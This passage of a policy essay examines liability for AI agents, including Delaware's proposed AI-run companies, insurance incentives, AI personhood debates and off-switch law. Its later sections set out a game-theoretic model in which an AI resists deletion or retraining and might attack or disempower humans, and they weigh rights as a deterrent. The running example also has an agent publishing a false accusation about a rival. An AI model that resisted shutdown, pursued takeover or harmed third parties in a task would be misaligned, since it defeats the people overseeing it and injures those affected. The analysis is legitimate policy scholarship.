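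The shop would argue that section 81-303 expressly rules out liability by way of contribution. It could add that testing the AIC's capital at the time of the act would serve little purpose if the member had to cover later losses anyway. The rival would reply that the shield covers only liability that arises "solely" from being a member, and that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation. It could also argue that the creditors' right is of little use if it disappears when the company cannot pay.

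The shop might try to avoid the argument by dissolving the AIC at once and claiming that nobody has to keep a dissolved company capitalised. Whether this works might depend on when the duty to keep it capitalised arose, which could be when the agent published the accusation, when the rival sued or when the rival won.

The draft's supporters have described the shield differently. Zeberkiewicz compared it to the protection any LLC gives its owners, which suits the shop, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the member loses its protection where it "fails to capitalize the company", which suits the rival.

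The table shows roughly what the rival could collect under each reading. It leaves out the oil order and assumes that the stock sells at cost, the disputed charge comes to nothing, and the AIC has no insurance (the draft does not require any). The AIC's other supplier, which is owed $10,000, shares the money in proportion to its claim.

| The member's remaining money | If the shield prevails | If the duty to add capital prevails |
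|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| $40,000, as in the shop's case | $49,000 | $88,500 |
| $5 million | $49,000 | $600,000 |

The choice of reading matters most when the member is rich. But a rich company could set up a subsidiary to be the member and leave little money in it. An applicant must show adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require the member to keep that capital.

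Another clause adds to the confusion by requiring an AIC to reimburse its member for most sums that the member incurs in lawsuits because it is the member. The clause makes exceptions for breaches of loyalty or care and for improper withdrawals, but not for failing to add capital. Read literally, it could let a shop that had paid $585,000 into its AIC after a lawsuit ask for the money back. A court would probably not agree, but the drafters should add the missing exception.

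The rival could also sue the shop for its own carelessness in setting up the agent, because the shield does not cover a member's own conduct. For that claim, the rival would have to prove the same thing as under present law. The presumptions about knowledge and intent make its claim against the AIC easier to prove, but the AIC may have much less money than the shop to pay damages.

### The case for AICs

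Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

Supporters reply that agents are already doing business and that someone should be accountable for them. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to its trading platforms and that no party was clearly accountable when agents' transactions went wrong. He overstates the problem, because American law already treats an agent's orders as those of the person or company using it.

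The draft's better argument is that a shop's AIC remains the same company, with the same bank account, even if the shop runs forty copies of its agent or replaces the model overnight. An injured person therefore does not have to work out which piece of software to blame.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also warn that autonomous businesses without a legal home will move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. An anonymous DAO is a good example. But people who want to avoid the courts are unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

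It is less clear why an honest business would want an AIC. An ordinary Delaware LLC already limits its owner's liability, has no minimum capital and can last forever. Its human manager can routinely follow an agent's advice, much as Andon Labs has carried out Luna's proposals in San Francisco. An AIC might appeal to a company that wants to operate without a human manager or to be exempt from state licences and regulations. Applicants could request exemptions, although the agency in charge of a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

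Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". The trial would earn little, because each AIC would pay an annual tax of only $1,000. Even 1,000 of them would add just $1 million, or 0.05% of what the state now collects from companies. The larger gain would come if the form became permanent and businesses from other states adopted it. LoPucki thought this kind of competition for registrations would defeat any ban.

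### Secrecy, appeals and Norm Ai

Anything an AIC's member submits to the regulators, including accident reports, would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share it with other regulators and grand juries, but a journalist could not demand to see it. Companies may report mistakes more readily if the reports stay private, and some records would contain trade secrets, but neither reason justifies hiding the fact that an accident happened. The committee could publish a short account of each accident without naming the company.

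An injured person could still ask a court to make the AIC hand over its own records. But the member only has to keep them for two years after the test ends, and people can bring some claims up to three years after the AIC announces its dissolution. Someone who sued in the third year might find that the signed record of the agent's act no longer existed.

The draft also keeps the committee's decisions out of court. A company that the Secretary of State suspends could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs. The governor or the Secretary would appoint six of the ten voting members and could dismiss them at any time. The Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court would also vote, although disputes over AICs would go to the Court of Chancery, whose decisions are appealed to the Supreme Court.

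Quick, final decisions make sense when the state needs to stop an agent that is doing damage. There is less reason to shield approvals from review. If the committee excused an AIC from a safety rule, a competitor still bound by the rule could not ask a judge to review the decision. The restriction on review covers only official decisions, so the rival in the purchasing case could still sue the AIC for damages.

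Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, objects that the plan's co-authors are the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's article openly describes a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai and invites other companies to join. The draft gives Norm Ai no special role, and the person who mainly wrote it works for a law firm. But Norm Ai or its customers could apply to the sandbox, and the draft has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own for the committee.

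On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer to request documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. In the title of his press release, Comer complained of a "lack of transparency". Meyer's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter.

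Comer will soon lose the power to pursue the matter as chairman, because Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, will succeed him. Garcia has already told 13 allies of President Trump to preserve their records (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*), but he may have less interest in investigating a Democratic governor.

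### Keeping humans above the agent

Argentina's government gave its proposal a bolder name, the "non-human corporation", although the bill still required humans. The proposal led to an exchange between President Javier Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the government retreated in August 2026. The name of any such company matters less than what the humans behind it must do and how much they must pay.

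A two-tier structure would give those humans a clearer job. The agent would run an operating company limited to a stated purpose. Humans would control the holding company that owns it, so they could replace the agent or close the business. Supporters are developing a pilot in the European Union that would use limited companies, so it would not need a new type of company. In countries that require human directors, such as Germany, a person would still have to hold the legal power to manage the operating company.

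A Delaware AIC whose member is a company would formally look much the same. But an AIC's member may provide the capital and otherwise leave the agent alone, whereas the holding company exists to control it. Delaware's draft is also stricter about capital. The parent of an ordinary company normally has no duty to replace capital the company loses, so the rival could not even argue that the holding company owed a contribution.

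Suppose the shop's owner uses this structure and puts $40,000 into each company. The holding company's managers can remove the agent as soon as they discover the $60,000 order. The rival can claim against the operating company, but must share whatever is left there with the oil supplier. It can reach the holding company's $40,000 only by proving that the people there were themselves careless. Carelessness would be easier to prove if they had approved the accusation before the agent published it than if they had never looked at the agent's posts, so the owner's lawyer might well advise them not to read them.

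## Would legal standing make AI agents answerable?

If an agent runs a company, the rival supplier can sue the company, but the company may have little money, and its owner may prefer not to know what the agent publishes. Some scholars would let the agent itself own property, make contracts and pay for the harm it does. They argue that an agent with assets could compensate people no one else has to compensate, and that a very capable agent might behave better if it had something to lose.

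### When nobody was careless

In an example from AI Frontiers, an advanced agent harms someone, but it is hard to show that any particular person or company was negligent. Alexander and colleagues explain that the law treats harm with no responsible person behind it as an act of God, like storm damage, which poorly describes what an autonomous agent does.

The argument for standing starts from cases in which careful people use an agent that still does harm. The injured person should not have to bear the loss, but it seems unfair to charge people who did nothing wrong. The agent should therefore own assets from which a court can pay the victim.

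Careful use can end badly. The shop in the purchasing case might have bought a reputable agent, set it up well and checked its posts every day, and the agent could still have published the false accusation between two checks. The claim about unfairness is weaker. Careful employers already pay for their staff's torts, and an American who keeps a tiger generally pays if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage was. The law makes them bear the risks of the activity because they chose it and benefit from it, and the law could treat a shop that uses an agent the same way.

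Someone also has to supply the agent's assets. If the shop gives its agent $20,000, the shop still pays for the harm, but only up to a limit it chose itself. The argument works best when there is no owner left to charge, as with the agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine outliving its owner.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant object to that limit in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) and warn that people would hide behind artificial persons, although they accept that a legislature could make software a legal person. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which a group of governments set up as a separate legal person to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the governments did not owe its debts. The council's creditors were banks and metal traders. Unlike the rival supplier,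 they could at least have asked for guarantees.

### A $50,000 precaution

Besides compensating victims, liability affects whether anyone tries to prevent harm. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a precaution costing $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, but whether the owner takes it depends on how much the owner could lose.

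| What the owner could lose | Expected saving from the precaution | Does the owner take it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (full liability) | $100,000 | Yes |
| $5 million | $50,000 | Makes no difference |
| $1 million (the assets of one entity) | $10,000 | No |
| $50,000 (the assets of one of 20 entities) | $500 | No |

An owner who puts the agent into an entity with $1 million saves only $10,000 by taking the precaution, so running the risk is cheaper. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It applies to ordinary companies too, but Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities make it worse (his paper is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. The last row shows an owner who has split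 the $1 million equally among 20 entities, only one of which causes the harm.

A minimum capital rule could restore the incentive, but in this example it would have to require more than $5 million per entity, so a shop with $80,000 could not use such an agent. The incentive also depends on how regulators calculate the minimum. Under the 99.5% rule in insurance regulation, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A disaster with a 0.4% chance each year falls outside that standard, so an entity would not have to hold any capital against it. The rule would therefore give the entity's owner no reason to cut the chance to 0.2%, because doing so would not reduce the capital required.

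Compulsory insurance would pay the victim without tying up so much money. Priced at cost, insurance for the full $10 million would be $200,000 a year without the precaution and $100,000 with it, so an owner who had to insure would take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check whether the owner has taken the precaution. If every owner pays the same premium, taking the precaution saves the owner nothing, and insurance has removed even the small $10,000 incentive. The owner of the $1 million entity would not insure voluntarily, because the owner's expected loss without insurance is only $20,000 a year.

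Insurers face another difficulty, because many entities run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 entities each have a 1% chance a year of causing $10 million of harm. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and can cover them with an annual premium of $100,000 from each entity. If a single defect in the model causes all the accidents, the insurer typically gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other, when it owes $10 billion but collects only $100 million in premiums.

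The developer is often the only one who can find such a defect, so Zucca wants developers to bear most of the loss that AI entities cannot pay. In the example, the entity pays $1 million and leaves $9 million unpaid. A developer that owed the whole $9 million would save $90,000 a year by taking the precaution, but one that owed 5% of it would save only $4,500 a year. He chose 5% as a comparison because it is the minimum share of risk that a company must keep when it packages loans and sells them to investors.

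A developer that bore a little over half of the $9 million would take the $50,000 precaution. An $85,000 precaution would also be worth taking, but only a developer that bore about 94% of the $9 million would pay for it. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of that sum, or the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

He would accept limited liability for AI entities if the law combined the liability of all entities under common control, made developers liable for defects and required them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judged capital rules partly by the incentives they create. These conditions would answer much of the objection from Bryson and her co-authors. They would also make the agent's own standing less important, since compensation would depend mostly on the developer's money.

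### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more concerned with catastrophe than with compensation. Peter Salib is a law professor and Simon Goldstein a philosopher. They consider AIs that can do most economically valuable work, plan strategically and pursue goals that partly conflict with those of humans. Such an AI has what they call moderate power, meaning that it might win a fight against humanity but could also lose. Their argument does not require it to be conscious. It has four steps:

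1. Present law lets an owner delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the owner's, which gives the AI a reason to resist.
2. Threats of punishment do not deter the AI, because it already expects to lose everything.
3. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue over damage, humans and AIs could trade, and in the long run trade would be worth more to both than a fight.
4. An AI with property has something that a court can take away, so fines and other penalties begin to work.

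Salib and Goldstein model the present situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently disempowering or destroying humans. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
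| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same holds for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring one another. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

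Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile to solve the problem. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them but have to treat it better, which moves an amount *t* from their 5,000 to the AI. The AI obeys only if *t* is more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans keep to the arrangement only if it leaves them more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI, so *t* must be less than 2,000. A value of 1,500 meets both conditions. But if attacking a side that does not fight back is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *t* has to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep their promise, because every improvement in its treatment leaves them with less.

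Trade creates value, so both sides can gain. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. In the model, each side gains 3 from an honest exchange. Without courts, a side that takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, so nobody trades. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, which is less than the gain from trading honestly.

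A side can attack only once, for a gain of 5,000, but it can trade indefinitely, gaining 3 each time. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The two sides need many small bargains that ordinary courts can handle, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce a contract against attacking.

### What the game assumes

The result depends on how much both sides value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which makes each exchange count for less than the one before, and write that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. With their numbers, that holds only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. At 0.1%, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better. The discount can also represent the risk that trade will stop, so a one-in-a-thousand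 chance at each exchange that humans would cancel the AI's rights could be enough to make attacking worthwhile. Larger gains from each exchange would keep trade the better choice at higher discounts.

Trust matters too, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. Suppose each side chooses once between attacking and a long series of trades worth 10,000. The AI does better by trading if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that humans will trade. If the series is worth only 5,001, that chance has to be above 99.9%. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights could give them some of this confidence, particularly if humans do it early, while AIs are still weak and the grant is clearly voluntary.

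Humans also need something to sell, but Salib and Goldstein do not assume that people will remain better than AIs at any particular task. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need to stay alive, it may gain more by taking theirs than by trading with them.

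There is evidence that trade can make people less willing to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial that gave some Israelis the chance to trade shares from both sides of the conflict, which made them more likely to vote in support of peace. But AIs, unlike these investors, might become thousands of times more numerous or capable within a few years.

A fine works only on an agent that needs what the court takes to pursue its goals. AI Frontiers points out that the agent need not feel fear, since any goal would require money or computing power, and a judge could cut off either. That is plausible for the AIs in the game. But an agent whose only goal is to keep a shop stocked has no use for savings, so emptying its account would change its behaviour only if the loss made it harder to keep the shop stocked. Salib and Goldstein would not expect rights to achieve much here either, because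 they think rights make little difference to the risk from systems that people can easily control.

### The danger of losing control

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, fear that almost any right granted to AI would lead to others, until humans lost power over the systems they had made. They see Delaware's plan for companies run by AI agents as a grant of corporate rights in practice. They want the law to require control by a natural person. They also want every AI to be registered and its decisions to be readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI as a shield against liability.

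The history of companies gives this fear some support. Since 2010, American companies have had a constitutional right to spend money independently on elections, which goes far beyond what they need to trade. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, considers corporate rights the best comparison for robot rights and argues that their main effect has been to weaken workers, consumers and voters. But Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants, even though both have far fewer political rights than citizens.

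They would also withhold some rights from AIs. An AI that could improve or copy itself without oversight might upset the balance that peace depends on, and one with full privacy could hide its plans. They suggest making an AI's other rights conditional on duties such as recording what it uses its computing power for. The penalty for secretly gaining power should reflect how much the breach helped the AI, because it may not have harmed anyone yet.

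Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights could backfire. An AI might trade peacefully for years, use its wealth to become far stronger than humans and then attack, leaving humans worse off than if they had fought it at the start. They think this is less likely than an early conflict would be if AIs had no rights. AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status.

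Salib and Goldstein's plan could easily include registration and readable records, but not control by a natural person. Property gives an AI a reason to cooperate only if the AI's owner cannot take it back at will, and an owner who cannot do that has given up part of the control that Hoel and Aguirre demand. The choice between the two proposals depends largely on whether developers can build very capable agents that reliably accept correction. If they can, humans don't need to grant AIs rights in return for cooperation. Otherwise, a law that puts a human in control may not achieve much in practice.

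### Treating AI as a product

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a rival solution. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes a model bill for American states that would classify the most powerful AI models as products under each state's existing liability law and rule out personhood for them. Under the bill, a company could never defend itself by claiming that its model "acted on its own".

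The bill would cover general-purpose models that were trained with 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure if nobody controlled them. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. A victim could sue the company using the model together with the developer and the distributor, and each would bear a share based on its contribution to the harm. Contracts that shift the developer's liability onto other businesses would be void.

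Developers have resisted this classification. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in Florida, in which the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy sued the chatbot company Character.AI. The company argued that its chatbot was a service, so product liability law did not apply, and that users had a constitutional right to receive its words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument when the company asked her to dismiss the case. The institute wants to settle the question by statute because courts elsewhere are still unsure.

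The bill would improve the incentives in the $50,000 example. A developer that might have to pay $10 million for a defect has good reason to take the precaution, and it cannot avoid liability by putting each agent into a separate entity. But a victim generally has to prove that the product was defective. The bill directs courts to consider factors such as testing, security and human control, so a developer that handled all of these well might owe nothing. Some victims would therefore still go uncompensated. A compensation fund or compulsory insurance could fill that gap.

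### Would rights prevent a shutdown?

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have expressed a fear that if an AI had rights, people might no longer be allowed to switch it off when it became dangerous. Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to this fear in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*.

Alexander and Simon see no such problem for an agent with the same kind of status as a company. The state creates companies and can dissolve them, but an agent's user would not have that power. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an agent could sue over its own destruction, so a shop owner who can delete her agent today might then face a lawsuit for doing so. She could still end its role by cancelling its access to the shop's inbox and bank account, as she would with a human buyer she had dismissed.

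The problem is harder if the law recognises an AI as a natural person with a basic right to continue existing. Alexander and Simon do not propose this status for present systems or recommend building any that would qualify. They ask what American law should do if such systems appear, and they distinguish an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends the AI but preserves its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its current state, so that someone can restart it. A kill-switch deletes it. Deletion would be hard to justify, but a mandatory off-switch could be lawful if the AI's case received a proper review. The law already permits temporary restrictions on human liberty for public safety, such as quarantine, detention before trial and involuntary commitment to hospital, and governments have a duty to protect human life.

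The review must not delay suspending an AI. Knight Capital's software did its damage in about 45 minutes, less time than a judge needs to arrange a hearing. Arrest law offers a workable model. American police can arrest a suspect in public without a warrant if they have good grounds, but a judge must generally review the arrest within 48 hours. An official could likewise suspend an AI at once and justify it afterwards.

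A suspension that never ends would differ little from deletion, so the law would need to set dates for further reviews and decide who pays to store the AI. The law would also have to cover copies, because suspending one of 40 would leave the other 39 running.

Other theories of AI rights would leave less room for suspending an AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that as long as humans deny AIs rights, AIs will only pretend to share human values. It would protect them from any outside interference without their consent, including even a temporary suspension. *Debatable AI Persons* considers a compromise called "patchy rights", under which an AI might have full rights in some areas and none in others. Officials could pause or modify it more readily than they can detain a human, but only through a formal process. A legislature that wanted both AI rights and a reliable off-switch would have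 to include the power to suspend in the law that granted the rights.

### What the rival would recover

The table compares what the rival supplier could collect for its $600,000 loss. It leaves out the oil order and assumes the agent published the accusation carelessly. The shop has $80,000, including any money it has given the agent, and has no insurance unless the law requires it. Insurers and developers can pay in full.

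| Rule | The shop was careful | The shop was careless |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is the shop's tool | $0 | $80,000 |
| The shop is liable for the agent as for an employee | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| The agent owns $20,000, and the shop is liable for its own carelessness | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| The agent owns $20,000 and is the only possible defendant | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The agent owns $20,000 and must carry $600,000 of insurance | $600,000 | $600,000 |
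| The AI model is a product, and the rival cannot claim for lost business | $0 | $80,000 |
| The developer owes every loss that a defect in its model causes | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Legal standing by itself helps the rival only if the shop was careful, and then by at most $20,000. Whether the shop gave the agent this money or the agent earned it doesn't matter, because under present law the shop would have owned the agent's earnings anyway. If the shop had divided the money equally among four agents, the rival could collect only $5,000, unless the law combined the agents' liability, as Zucca proposes. If the law made the shop liable for its agent as it would be for an employee, the rival would collect $80,000, and no new kind of legal person would be needed.

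The Future of Life Institute's bill may not help the rival. American product liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property, but the rival has lost customers. The shop's agent might also run on a model too small for the bill to cover.

Under a broader rule, the rival would still have to prove that a defect in the model caused its loss. It could argue that developers know web pages can mislead agents, and that a sound model would not repeat a competitor's accusation as fact. The developer would probably reply that the shop had no reason to let a program for ordering stock publish anything.
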